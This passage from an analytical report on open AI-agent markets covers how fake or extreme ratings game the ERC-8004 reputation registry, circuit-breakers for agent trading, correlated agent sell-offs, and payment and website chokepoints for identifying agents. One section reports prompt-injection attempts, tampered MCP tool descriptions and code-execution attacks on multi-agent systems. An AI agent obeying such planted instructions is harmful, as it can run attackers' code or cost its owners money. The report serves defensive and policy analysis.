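| Base | $0.0027 | $2.70 |

Using a fresh wallet for each rating would add a little to these totals. But an attacker may not need fresh wallets, because the contract doesn't limit how often one wallet can rate the same agent. On Base, one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times.

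Attackers rarely need 1,000 ratings anyway. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *t*. Suppose the translator has 20 honest ratings that average 85 and wants to show 90. A single rating of 190 is enough, and the contract accepts it because it has no 100-point limit. A rival could use the same trick in reverse. The most-reviewed agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero.

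Restoring the limit would help only a little. With ratings capped at 100, the number of perfect scores needed is

*n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*)

rounded up. The translator would need ten, which cost less than three cents on Base. Most agents have far fewer ratings than that. Among ratings that seemed to use a 100-point scale, the median agent on every network needed just one perfect score to reach 90.

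Xiong and colleagues compared the cost of a false rating with what an attacker might gain, using x402 payments to agents on Base. Among agents with at least one traceable payment, the median total received was $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a false rating, and the mean was $16.74. The true amounts are probably higher, because these totals leave out payments made through escrow or to wallets that several agents share. But past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker could steal, and the researchers didn't examine whether false ratings had cost any customer money.

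### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that a score has to meet before anyone can rely on it. The registry fails all of them:

| Condition | What they found | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings measure the same thing on the same scale | Quality scores, yes/no checks and revenue share one field | Give every tag a fixed unit and range |
| A few bad ratings can't move the score far | One extreme rating can move the average anywhere | Use a median and cap each reviewer's influence |
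| Each rating reflects a real transaction | 98.7% to 100% of reviews cite no payment or task | Require a payment or task that others can verify |
| Faking a score costs more than it earns | One rating costs less than six cents | Make influence cost more as the money at stake grows |

The first problem affects honest reviewers too. On Ethereum, some customers seem to have used a five-point scale under the tag "review", and others a 100-point scale. A rating of 5 could therefore mean perfect or terrible, and filtering by that tag doesn't help.

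The designers would reply that they never offered the raw average as a measure of trust. The specification warns that unfiltered averages are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and it leaves scoring to outside services. Singh writes that early participants in the discussion feared a single official score would invite gaming and give too much power to whoever set the formula. On this view, the registry's job is to publish the raw data in a common format, which it does. Some services already build on that data. Quicknode's explorer, for example, gives less weight to reviews from wallets with little history.

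That defence is reasonable for the standard, but it doesn't help a buyer who needs a score now. Outside services still use the same reviews. If almost nine in ten rated agents on Base have no feedback except from flagged wallets, a strict filter leaves those agents without a score, while a lenient one counts fake reviews. Singh recommends counting reviews with proof of payment, but fewer than one in 100 had any, and the contract doesn't check the proof. A buyer would have to look up each payment and confirm that it went from the reviewer to the agent.

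### Would the repairs work?

Xiong and colleagues also recommend a standard test for whether an agent is active and a default filter that counts reviewers who share a funder as a single reviewer. They haven't built or tested any of the repairs.

Fixing the units for ratings looks like the easiest improvement, since it would stop revenue figures from being averaged with quality scores. Using a median would stop a single extreme rating from skewing the result, but it would do little to protect agents with few reviews. If the translator has two honest ratings, three fake ones can decide the median, at a cost of less than a cent on Base.

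Requiring a payment would be a stronger test, but an owner can pay its own agent from another wallet and lose only the fees. A fake review would become expensive only if part of the payment went to someone else, such as a marketplace that takes a commission, and honest customers would pay that commission too.

Grouping reviewers by who funded their wallets would catch careless operators, but a careful one could fund each wallet from a different source. Honest reviewers who funded their wallets through the same exchange might also have to share a single vote. The researchers suggest grouping reviewers by verified identity as another option, but this again runs into the shortage of trusted issuers.

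*AgentValve* (2026) instead limits the money at risk, because a buyer's agent that turns a global score directly into a payment decision could lose any amount. The capacity that honest agents extend to a part of the trust network limits how much can flow there, and fake agents inside that part can't raise that limit. Buyers could adopt this kind of limit without waiting for the registry's scores to be repaired.

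### What has changed since

Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the standard's proposers at Ethereum and revised the paper after hearing back. They don't report what the proposers said, or any commitment to change the contracts. On 9 September, Singh still described a registry that any wallet could write to without proof of payment. The standard was still a draft, although the identity and reputation registries had spread to more than 20 networks.

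The Validation Registry was also still missing from the official main-network contracts. Singh says the team withdrew it to rework it with developers of trusted execution environments, hardware that can prove what code it ran. Other groups have started to fill the gap. Nillion offers a network that checks whether agents are running and records the result through ERC-8004's interfaces. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, the developers of AgentChain and AgentBond described systems in which agents lose a deposit if they cheat. Both had put their contracts on test networks, where the money isn't real.

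### Registries that check their members

Anyone could join the study's registries on all three networks, so the results can't show how much an entry check would have prevented. Even if a registry counted each verified owner only once, a verified company could still rate a rival it had never hired, and verified customers could use different rating scales.

Checking web domains would be a cheaper, partial measure. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a draft system that ties each agent to a domain name and a certificate, and keeps a public record of registrations. If a rating system accepted only one review per domain and a domain cost $5, 1,000 false reviews would cost $5,000 instead of $2.70. The rating system would have to count only main domains, because a domain's owner can create any number of subdomains for free.

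Even a direct comparison could mislead. Owners who plan to cheat would tend to avoid a registry that asks for their names, so it might have fewer fake reviews than ERC-8004, which is open, partly because the cheats had stayed there.

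## Can a circuit-breaker work when nobody runs the market?

Identity and reputation help a buyer decide whom to deal with. A circuit-breaker responds to activity in the market, so it can stop a flood of bad orders even if nobody knows who placed them. It has five parts: a warning sign, a threshold, an action, someone entitled to act, and a rule for resuming. A firm can supply all five for its own agent, and a marketplace can supply them for its members. But nobody has the right to halt the whole open market or to decide when the halt ends.

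### How stock exchanges halt trading

American exchanges run two kinds of breaker. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide on the investor-education site of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the current rules. One breaker stops the whole market when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls too far in a day. The other pauses a single share when its price reaches the edge of a band around its average over the previous five minutes. Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for agent markets:

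| Part | Whole US stock market | Single US share | Proposed agent market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger sign | Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | Price at the edge of its band | Surge in transactions, one group taking over resources, or new tools appearing unusually fast |
| Threshold | 7%, 13% or 20% | 5%, 10% or 20% for most shares, lasting 15 seconds | Left open |
| Action | Halt of at least 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% | Five-minute pause | Higher charges, slower access or a pause on all non-essential activity |
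| Who may act | The exchanges, under common rules | The exchanges, under common rules | The market's operator |
| Resuming | Auctions set new prices | After the pause | Once someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it |

Resuming trading takes the most work. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) explains that traders can still cancel orders during a halt and send new ones for the auction that sets the reopening price. On two of the NYSE group's exchanges, software runs the auction within a permitted price range. If it finds no price in that range, it widens the range and tries again five minutes later. The group's options exchanges cancel any trade made after the circuit-breaker triggers.

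According to Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*, the original 1988 circuit-breaker stopped trading for an hour after the Dow Jones index fell 250 points. Exchanges later switched to percentages, since a fixed number of points becomes a smaller share of the index as it rises. An agent market would outgrow a fixed threshold much faster. Forter saw agent orders grow sixteenfold in the autumn of 2026, which means they doubled about every three weeks. A breaker set in September at twice the normal volume would have tripped on an ordinary day by October.

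### Do halts calm traders or frighten them?

*Critical Market Crashes* gives arguments for and against circuit-breakers. A halt gives brokers time to contact their clients and collect money from them. But traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid getting stuck, and a halt also traps people who need to sell. In the crash of 1987, France, Switzerland and Israel had strict breakers and also some of the largest losses. The breakers didn't prevent those losses, though this doesn't show that they caused them.

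The flash crash of 6 May 2010 offers some support for halts. It temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off American shares, according to Reid and colleagues. The main share-index futures contract stopped falling after its Chicago exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. But many individual shares on other exchanges kept falling for several minutes, and a few traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 of the most extreme trades. They also introduced circuit-breakers for single shares, which the current price bands replaced in 2013, according to NYSE.

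On 24 August 2015, the price bands paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds, and the pauses caused problems of their own. Dealers normally keep an exchange-traded fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they couldn't value those shares while trading in them was paused. The prices of some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

China's market-wide breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that night. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to do so as soon as trading resumed.

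The American thresholds are further apart. tastylive's *stock market circuit breakers explained* reports that the market-wide breaker tripped four times in two weeks during the COVID crash in March 2020. The fall did not reach 13% on any of those days, though nobody knows what would have happened without the halts.

Researchers call the rush to trade before a halt the magnet effect. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) found that on crash days, offers to buy a share vanished as its price neared the daily limit, while offers to sell rose sharply. The paper presents this as confirmation of the effect, but panic could produce a similar pattern without a limit. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes the research as divided. One study of the Korean market found a magnet effect, while another, of Treasury bond futures, found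 that prices tended to reverse. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which halts and price limits with matching settings slowed a fall about equally well.

Agents could be quicker than people to rush to leave a market before trading halts, because software can constantly calculate how close the market is to a published threshold. Reid and colleagues, like Tomašev and colleagues, would keep an agent market's triggers secret. Stock exchanges publish theirs, which lets traders plan and makes it harder for an exchange to halt trading for its own benefit.

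### What exchanges have that agent markets lack

American exchanges can halt together because the regulator knows who they all are. In 2012 the SEC approved the market-wide halt rules for 15 exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, after they had all filed for the same change. When the Texas Stock Exchange was preparing to open in July 2026, it registered with the SEC and applied to join the price-band plan.

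The exchanges also rely on the same measurements. Everyone sees the same S&P 500, and NYSE's exchanges wait for price bands from a common data feed before they resume trading in shares listed elsewhere. The open agent market has no complete list of venues, no index and no common feed. The bookshop and its translator don't even need a venue, because their servers can deal directly and settle through x402.

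Setting thresholds also requires data on past normal trading. In 2026, the SEC approved price bands in phases for the overnight trading that several exchanges are about to introduce. The exchanges said in their SEC filing that they will use data from the first phase to design the bands for the second. For daytime trading, where the exchanges have years of data, the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to adjust the bands. A new agent marketplace could also start with temporary thresholds, but its data would cover only its own members.

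### Stopping one agent

A firm can stop its own agent without any of this shared infrastructure. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how often an agent acts and calls tools and on how many resources it uses, but they warn that the right thresholds are difficult to find.

Suppose the bookshop's agent normally makes 40 tool calls an hour and the shop sets a limit of 200. A fault makes the agent ask the same seller for a quote over and over. After the 200th call, the software around the model refuses any more until the owner has looked at the log and restarted the agent. A spending cap would not have stopped this, because quotes are free.

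When an agent reaches its limit, it should stop trading. An agent that sells when its client's losses pass 15% is also following a limit, but the sale pushes prices down and may trigger the same rule in other agents.

Stopping one agent may also leave its work running elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an interruption has to reach every task the agent has delegated. If the bookshop's agent has hired a proofreading agent, the proofreader will keep working, and perhaps spending money, until someone tells it to stop.

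*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that if someone compromises the breaker, the agent should be disconnected by default. That is sensible for the bookshop, which would lose only a few hours. But disconnecting an airline's agent that rebooks stranded passengers could do serious harm, and an attacker could force the disconnection just by damaging the breaker.

### When one marketplace halts

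A marketplace can stop dealings on its own platform, but agents can go elsewhere. Suppose marketplaces A, B and C each normally handle 1,000 orders a minute. A and B halt at 2,000, and C has no breaker. A faulty software update then makes many buyers' agents place the same order repeatedly. Whenever a marketplace halts, 80% of its orders move in equal parts to those still open:

| Stage | Orders per minute at A | At B | At C | Total |
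|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Faulty update | 2,100 | 1,300 | 1,100 | 4,500 |
| A halts | 0 | 2,140 | 1,940 | 4,080 |
| B halts | 0 | 0 | 3,652 | 3,652 |

B was well below its limit until A halted. The two halts removed only 19% of the orders and left C with more than 3.5 times its normal volume. C also has little reason to halt, since it earns commission on the orders that A and B turn away.

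The result depends on how easily agents can move. If only 20% of A's orders had moved, because the other buyers had money in A's escrow or wanted sellers who trade only there, B would have stayed open at 1,510 orders a minute and C at 1,310. A's halt would then have cut total orders by 37%.

A could also have slowed down instead of halting. Accepting 2,000 orders a minute and rejecting the other 100 would hardly have affected B and C. Slowing works well when the danger is overload, but if the orders are harmful, A would still be processing 2,000 of them a minute. Tomašev and colleagues suggest responding in steps, starting with higher charges or slower access for particular agents and keeping a full pause for the worst cases.

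False alarms are hard to avoid when software checks constantly. At one check a minute, or 525,600 a year, a breaker that ordinary bursts of activity trip once in every 10,000 checks will make A halt needlessly about 53 times a year. If there are two real emergencies a year, fewer than one halt in 25 will be justified, and staff may start to restart the market without investigating. Stock exchanges filter out very short price spikes with the 15-second wait. A could wait for three high readings in a row, but that would let through two more minutes of bad orders.

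A rival could also trip the breaker deliberately. Raising A's volume from 1,000 to 2,000 orders a minute takes 1,000 fake orders, which would cost $1 if A charged a tenth of a cent for each. If A counted only orders whose buyers had put $80 into escrow, the rival would need $80,000, although it might get most of that back by cancelling. A could also count at most ten orders from each owner, but then it would have to know who the owners are.

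### Failures that spread through shared tools

Attackers are already trying to plant hidden instructions where agents will read them. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempts on Moltbook in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one source. The study did not count how many agents obeyed. They also cite experiments in which tampered tool descriptions on live MCP servers were highly effective against agents. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) lists published tests in which attackers got multi-agent systems to run code of their choice in 58% to 90% of trials.

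That paper uses a branching process, the mathematics behind simple epidemic models, to work out when one compromised agent can start an outbreak. In the simplest version, each compromised agent contacts *n* others and compromises each one with probability *p*. The outbreak can keep growing if *np* is greater than 1. With six contacts and a 25% chance of success, *np* is 1.5. If a limit outside the agent's control cuts its contacts to three, *np* falls to 0.75, and an outbreak will reach four agents on average, including the first, before it dies out.

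Such limits can work even if some owners refuse them. If a share *c* of agents has the limit, the average number of new victims is 1.5 − 0.75*c*, which drops below 1 once more than two-thirds of agents have it. This assumes that agents with and without the limit mix at random. But attackers would look for agents without it, or for a tool that thousands of agents use. Limits on agents' messages do little against a compromised tool, because the agents contact the tool themselves. Somebody has to switch off the tool or get its users to block it.

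To contain a failure precisely, that person also needs to know which agents depend on the tool. *Recursive Governance* (2026) works through a case with 17 agents. When one fails, the system blocks the six that depend on it, directly or through others, and leaves the other ten running. The method needs a complete map of these dependencies, and nobody has one for the open market. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reviews proposals such as firewalls for agents' data and monitoring tools that work like antivirus software, and finds none of them mature enough for confident use.

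### Agents that all react alike

Agents can also cause a crash without passing anything to one another if they all react to the same signal. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Automated trading programs read it, and American share prices briefly fell.

At a central bankers' forum in Portugal in June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents trained in similar ways on similar data could all respond identically to a shock, and turn a small fall into a rout before people could step in (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). Better models might not reduce this risk. In the simulations in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), more capable models behaved more alike, which made prices more accurate when their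 shared information was right but became a liability when it was false.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, tested possible safeguards in a simulated stock market where AI agents manage clients' savings. The simulation works as follows:

1. Each agent forms a view of 20 American shares. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part comes from the agent's model provider and part is specific to the client.
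2. The agent adjusts the portfolio when the client talks to it, which happens more often after large price moves.
3. Every day, an automatic risk check may also sell shares. Half the agents sell when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings once the client has lost more than 15% from the peak.
4. The agents' combined orders move prices, and the new prices feed into the next risk check.

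Kohli drew the underlying share returns from 1990–2022 data and had agents manage 5% of the market in the main version. Kohli measured danger by the five-day fall the agents caused, taking the level that only 1% of five-day periods exceed.

Shared AI models look like the obvious culprit. Kohli calculates how many independent investors a very large number of agents amounts to:

1 / {(1 − *h*)[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*]}

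Here *h* is the share of the variation in views that is specific to the client, *ρ* is the share of the rest that is common to all models, and *H* is the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. With Kohli's estimates of 0.4, 0.48 and 0.66, the answer is about 2. Ten equally popular providers would reduce *H* to 0.1 but raise the answer only to about 3.

Even so, more variety among providers did nothing to reduce the falls:

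| Measure | Change in the rare five-day fall | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally popular providers | 0% | ±5 points |
| Much more personalised views | +6% | ±3 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% | ±4 |
| Spreading each trade over five days | −24% | ±6 |
| Giving agents different risk settings | −52% | ±6 |
| Breaker that caps agents' total trading on heavy days | −35% | ±4 |
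| The last three together | −63% | ±4 |

An agent that likes one share usually sells another to buy it, so shared views mostly move money within the market. But the automatic risk checks make many agents sell everything at once, so the successful measures all act on those checks or on the trades that follow. Different settings helped most when agents were reacting to volatility, and slower trading when they were reacting to losses.

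A breaker worked much better as a backstop than on its own. Kohli's tightest breaker, used alone, reduced the rare fall by 59% but restricted trading on 54% of days. Combined with slower trades and varied settings, a looser breaker acted on only 0.7% of days. The combination had no measurable cost for clients.

Variety among providers did limit the damage when a single provider was compromised. False information sent through the dominant provider, which had 80% of agents, caused a fall of about 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it was sent through one of ten equal providers.

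All of this comes from a simulation in which Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The simulated market also has no traders who might profit by buying what the agents dump or by selling ahead of them. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the agents added 8.6 percentage points to a fall of 39.7%. The combined measures cut this to 2.5 points, but with a margin of error of 2.6.

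The main lesson may still carry over to shopping. Reid and colleagues describe how a small price cut by one insurer could make a huge number of consumers' agents switch to it at once, then leave together when it raises its price. A company that runs many agents could have them check prices at different times and require different savings before switching, without asking anyone's permission. Meta's Muse accounts for about half of the agent orders that Forter tracks, so Meta's settings could make a large difference.

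### Detecting correlation without sharing client data

Kohli's breaker needs to know how much all agents are trading, but no platform wants to show its clients' trades to competitors. The proposed solution needs only totals:

1. Each platform converts each client's net trade to a common scale and limits extreme values.
2. It adds up the results for all its clients.
3. The platforms combine their totals through secure aggregation, which hides each one. In a simple version, A adds a secret random number to its total and B subtracts the same number, so the numbers cancel out when someone adds the totals together.
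4. The system adds some random noise, so that nobody can work out one client's trades from the result.

If *N* agents each buy or sell one unit independently, their trades mostly cancel out, and the square of the net total averages about *N*. If they all make the same trade, it averages *N*². Dividing *N*² by the measured average therefore gives the effective number of independent agents. For 1,000 agents, an average of 1,000 means they all act independently, and an average of 500,000 means they behave like two independent agents.

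The noise can cause false alarms when few clients take part. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the breaker tripped on an extra 23 days in every 100, and it reduced the rare fall by 24% instead of 41%. With ten million clients, the noise made no difference.

This method would be harder to use in an open market. It works only for platforms that join and report honestly, and a platform could invent clients to hide a surge or set off a halt. Kohli also assumes that a supervisor broadcasts the signal and that platforms obey it.

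### Halting or undoing work across services

Reid and colleagues find that the parts needed for a wider halt already exist. Stock markets have circuit-breakers, software registries can restore earlier versions, and security teams have routines for handling incidents together. But no standards body has brought the operators together to combine these, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for ordering a halt. Reid and colleagues expect such a system to be cheaper to build while the open market is still forming, and think it may be impossible to add once agents operate at scale.

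A halt could also harm people in the middle of a deal. Suppose the translator has submitted the bookshop's $80 job when a halt takes the evaluator offline. If the deadline passes, ERC-8183's escrow refund could leave the shop with both the translation and its money. A safer halt would refuse new jobs, let unaffected ones finish and extend every deadline by the length of the interruption. The escrow contract has to allow for this from the start, because an outside service can't simply change a contract that is already running.

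Undoing what agents have already done is even harder. A registry can withdraw a bad tool and restore the old version, but that won't recover data the tool has already leaked. In 2010 the exchanges could cancel extreme trades because they had authority over both sides, but nobody has that authority over two strangers' wallets. For transfers that can't be reversed, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) identifies only two safeguards: preventive controls, such as sending large transfers through a separate process that no agent controls, and dividing the system into segments so that losses can't spread.

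Reid and colleagues also suggest a clearance period, in which a transaction waits before it becomes final. A one-hour wait on payments above $1,000 would give a warning time to arrive without delaying the bookshop's $80 payment. But a thief could split $10,000 into 125 payments of $80, so the rule would have to apply to the total that each owner's agents send. Someone would have to track that total across all the agents' wallets.

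## Could payment networks and websites turn away unidentified agents?

Nobody runs the open agent market, but its agents need payment services and websites that companies run. A chokepoint is a service that many agents depend on and whose operator can refuse or limit them. Card networks, stablecoin issuers, large websites and the content delivery networks that filter traffic for websites could all be chokepoints.

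How useful a chokepoint would be depends on what its operator can see and refuse, how much agent activity passes through it, and how easily agents can avoid it. A chokepoint may be strong on one of these and weak on another. A stablecoin issuer can see every transfer of its token but not who made it, while a bank knows who its customers are but sees only its own accounts.

| Operator | What it sees | What it can refuse | Activity it reaches | Ways round it |
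|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card network | Card, seller and amount, plus the agent if it pays with an agent token | Any payment on its cards | Many consumer purchases, few payments between agents | Ordinary card details, stablecoins |
| Stablecoin issuer | Wallet addresses and amounts | Transfers to or from a listed wallet | Payments in its own token | A new wallet or another token |
| Delivery network | Requests to the sites it serves | Requests that a site's owner doesn't want | Visits to its customers' sites | Other sites, or imitating a person |
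| Shop | What visitors do on its pages | Visits, logins and orders | Its own customers | Another shop |
| Bank | Logins and payments | Access to accounts | Its own customers | Another bank, which takes longer |

### How a card network marks an agent's payment

A payment token is a substitute card number that works only under set conditions. Online shops already use tokens for saved cards. Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that tokens account for nearly 60% of the network's online transactions worldwide. The networks can therefore add agents by issuing a new kind of token on a system that most sellers already accept.

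If the bookshop paid its translator $80 through Mastercard's programme, Agent Pay, the payment would run roughly as follows:

1. The agent's developer registers it, and Mastercard verifies it before it may pay.
2. The bookshop's owner links a card and sets limits. Mastercard issues an "agentic token", which works only for this agent and has limits for each session and each merchant, according to Eco, a payments vendor.
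3. The agent gives the translator's checkout page the token instead of the card number.
4. The translator's bank passes the payment to Mastercard, which recognises the token as an agent's. The bank that issued the card then approves or declines the payment.
5. If the owner later disputes the charge, Mastercard has a record of which agent acted and where it bought.

Mastercard has also begun to add Verifiable Intent, a record of what the consumer authorised. Its chief executive said in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Sees Agentic Commerce Growth Despite Travel Headwinds* that by April 2026 nearly all Mastercards could be used this way.

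Visa Intelligent Commerce, the rival programme, also uses tokens for payment. Visa has put more of its effort into helping sellers recognise agents before the agents pay. Its Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed requests, and its Agent Directory helps merchants tell verified agents from other automated traffic. Visa added an Agent Score for sellers in the summer of 2026.

Cards also supply some of the identity binding that the open market lacks, because a bank checked the cardholder when it opened the account, but the seller doesn't receive the result of that check. Birch notes that registration with a network shows that the network has a record of the agent, but gives the seller no portable, legally recognised proof of who the principal is or what the principal authorised. If the principal is a shell company, the agent's credential is "a well-signed statement about nobody". EMVCo, a standards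 body owned jointly by the big card networks, is working on proof of authorisation. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes a planned way for the parties to a card payment to look up the consumer's instructions to the agent.

The larger gap is agents that don't use the programmes. Mastercard's documentation, as PPC Land quotes it, promises that "only registered agents can transact", but this can hold only for payments with agentic tokens. If an agent types an ordinary card number into a checkout form, the network receives much the same message as when the cardholder types it, so it may mistake an unregistered agent for a person and fail to turn it away. Four in five of the agent orders Forter tracked in late November came from agents that click through a store's own pages. Some of these agents may have paid with tokens, so the figure doesn't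 measure how many payments went unmarked.

### Who loses money decides who refuses

Eco says that liability in Agent Pay follows the rules for other tokenised payments. The bank that issued the card bears the loss from fraud if the token was valid and the payment was within its limits, and the consumer can still ask the bank to reverse a charge. This is a vendor's summary, not the network's rulebook, and it doesn't settle who bears the loss when nobody committed fraud. For example, the bookshop's agent might stay within its limits but order a translation into Spanish by mistake. The translator delivered what the agent ordered, so the loss could fall on the bookshop, the agent's developer or the bank.

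Liability also determines which operator has a reason to turn agents away. Suppose a shop takes $200 orders from unidentified agents and makes $20 on each honest one. When an order is fraudulent, the bank takes the payment back and the shop loses goods that cost it $180. If a share *q* of the orders is fraudulent, the shop's average gain per order is

20(1 − *q*) − 180*q* = 20 − 200*q*

The shop should therefore keep accepting these agents until 10% of orders are fraudulent. If the card-issuing bank bears the loss instead, it earns perhaps $3 on the order and can lose $200, so it would want to refuse them once about 1.5% of orders were fraudulent.

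| Who bears the loss | Who has a reason to refuse | Fraud rate at which refusal pays |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Shop | 10% |
| Card-issuing bank | Bank | About 1.5% |
| Owner of a robbed stablecoin wallet | Neither the shop nor a bank | None |

In the last row, a thief pays the shop from someone else's wallet. The payment is final, so the shop keeps the money and has little financial reason to ask who sent it. A seller that wants to avoid chargebacks may prefer final payments. Moving fraud losses to the card-issuing bank makes refusal more likely, but it gives the shop less reason to check agents itself.

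### "Know Your Agent"

On 10 September 2026, Ant International (2026), Mastercard and Visa announced that they had begun work on a shared "Know Your Agent" framework. The name is modelled on "know your customer", the identity checks that banks make on account holders. The framework has three parts:

- Operator traceability links each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or business.
- Shared certification assesses each agent against requirements for security and behaviour.
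- Continuous monitoring uses identity and transaction data to keep reassessing the agent.

Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, called such interoperability "essential to making agentic commerce work at scale". Visa's Rubail Birwadker said trust has to grow along with the use of agents, and that collaboration could improve consistency and accountability.

Ant's involvement matters because many people don't pay by card. Ant runs Alipay+, which connects 150 million merchants to more than 50 digital wallets and banking apps. Digital wallets handled 56% of the value of online commerce worldwide in 2025, according to figures in The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks*, although many wallets are linked to a card.

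Ant's chief innovation officer, Jiang-Ming Yang, said that an agent registered with Ant would not need to register again with Visa or Mastercard. But under the joint announcement, each network keeps its own verification and decisions. Both can be true if the networks share the evidence from one registration and each decides for itself. An agent that Visa had expelled might then still pay through Mastercard. Separate decisions keep one mistake from cutting an honest agent off from all three networks, but they also make expulsion a weaker punishment.

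The framework doesn't yet let anyone register just once. The companies said they would "explore opportunities" to work towards common principles, starting in Singapore through a platform convened by the country's central bank. The plan also leaves what an agent may do mostly to the three companies' separate protocols. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) summarises an article in which Johnny Ayers, who runs the identity company Socure, says a check on agents has to establish who the agent is, confirm what it may do, keep it accountable and monitor its behaviour. The companies' list covers the other three requirements.

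### How many payments would this cover?

*Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but didn't disclose how many came from agents. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in October that agent commerce would stay very small relative to the whole business over the next four quarters. Visa had nearly 50 live AI partners and expected to double that number within months.

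In July, Mastercard cited an estimate that agents handle 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value. Huxiu gave the same two shares for Black Friday in America, so those figures may have been recycled from an estimate made before agent orders started rising rapidly in the autumn.

Because volume is low, Visa would give up little revenue by requiring agents to register today. The low volume also leaves the networks with little data on how honest agents normally behave, which they would need for the monitoring part of their framework.

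### Who can freeze a stablecoin payment?

Card programmes don't cover the bookshop's original purchase because it paid in a stablecoin through x402. The buyer's software signs an authorisation, which includes a time limit and a random number that prevents it from being used twice. The seller normally sends it to a facilitator, a service that submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee. The stablecoin's contract then checks the authorisation and moves the money.

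A facilitator, which submits payments for sellers, can refuse to submit one, for example because a wallet is on a sanctions list. But the seller can switch to another facilitator or run its own, so this check works only when the seller wants it.

Blocks by a stablecoin's issuer are harder to avoid. Circle, which issues USDC, the main stablecoin for x402, can blacklist a wallet in the token's contract. The contract then blocks every transfer to or from that wallet, whichever facilitator submits it. Tether, the largest stablecoin issuer, can do the same with its own token, and can also destroy frozen coins and issue replacements to someone else.

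In August 2022, Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC in wallets belonging to Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from, after the American government sanctioned it. Tether has frozen thousands of wallets, often at the request of police. Circle freezes wallets much less often and generally waits until it is legally required to. Neither company's practice would help the bookshop much, because an $80 payment for a gibberish translation is unlikely to interest the police or lead to a court order.

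A freeze can also come too late. Suppose a dishonest translator takes $80 from each of ten buyers a day and empties its wallet every night. After ten days it has taken $8,000, but freezing that wallet would catch at most one day's takings, or $800. The issuer could follow the money to the next wallet and freeze that too. But once the translator swaps the stablecoins for ether, Ethereum's own currency, nobody can freeze the money, because ether has no issuer.

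A freeze can also affect innocent people, because it applies to an address that many parties may share. Nearly all the payments that Xiong and colleagues traced from agent reviews on Base went into a single escrow contract. Freezing that contract to stop one cheat would have locked up everyone else's money.

Circle can also pause all USDC transfers on a blockchain, which would be the nearest thing to an emergency stop for x402. But a pause would stop people with no connection to agents from moving their USDC, so Circle would have a strong reason to reserve it for a fault in the token itself.

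Stablecoins still carry few everyday purchases, and Visa said in July that they had yet to grow beyond a few uses. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports 13 million agent payments on the XRP Ledger, a blockchain associated with Ripple. Visa processes about that many transactions in 25 minutes. Agents could move to stablecoins if the card networks became strict, but they may still have to deal with the same companies. Visa launched a platform for issuing and moving stablecoins in 2026. *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reports that in August Visa joined Mastercard, the stablecoin company Rain and about two dozen firms in a group to standardise how agents get authorisation to pay.

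### Filtering at the website's door

A website can refuse an agent before any payment. Many sites leave this to a delivery network, a company whose computers answer visitors on the site's behalf and pass on only some of the traffic. Cloudflare, one of the largest, serves roughly a fifth of all websites.

If a request is signed, the delivery network checks the signature and whether it recognises the operator. If it is unsigned, the network has to estimate whether a person sent it, using clues such as the internet address, the pace of the clicks and small details of how the software opens its connection. The site's owner then decides how to treat each group, and might admit recognised agents, test doubtful visitors and block the rest.

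The weak part is estimating which visitors are agents. Suppose a shop gets a million visits a day, of which 10,000 come from agents that pose as people. A filter that catches 90% of these agents and wrongly flags 1% of people would block 9,000 agents and 9,900 human customers, which most shops couldn't accept. A puzzle or a login request annoys wrongly flagged customers less than a block, but a capable agent may solve the puzzle or ask its owner to.

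Signatures avoid this problem for honest agents, because the filter can identify them from the signature. Dishonest agents can leave their requests unsigned, so signatures don't help the filter find them. A site can't require a signature from every visitor without blocking ordinary browsers, which don't send one.

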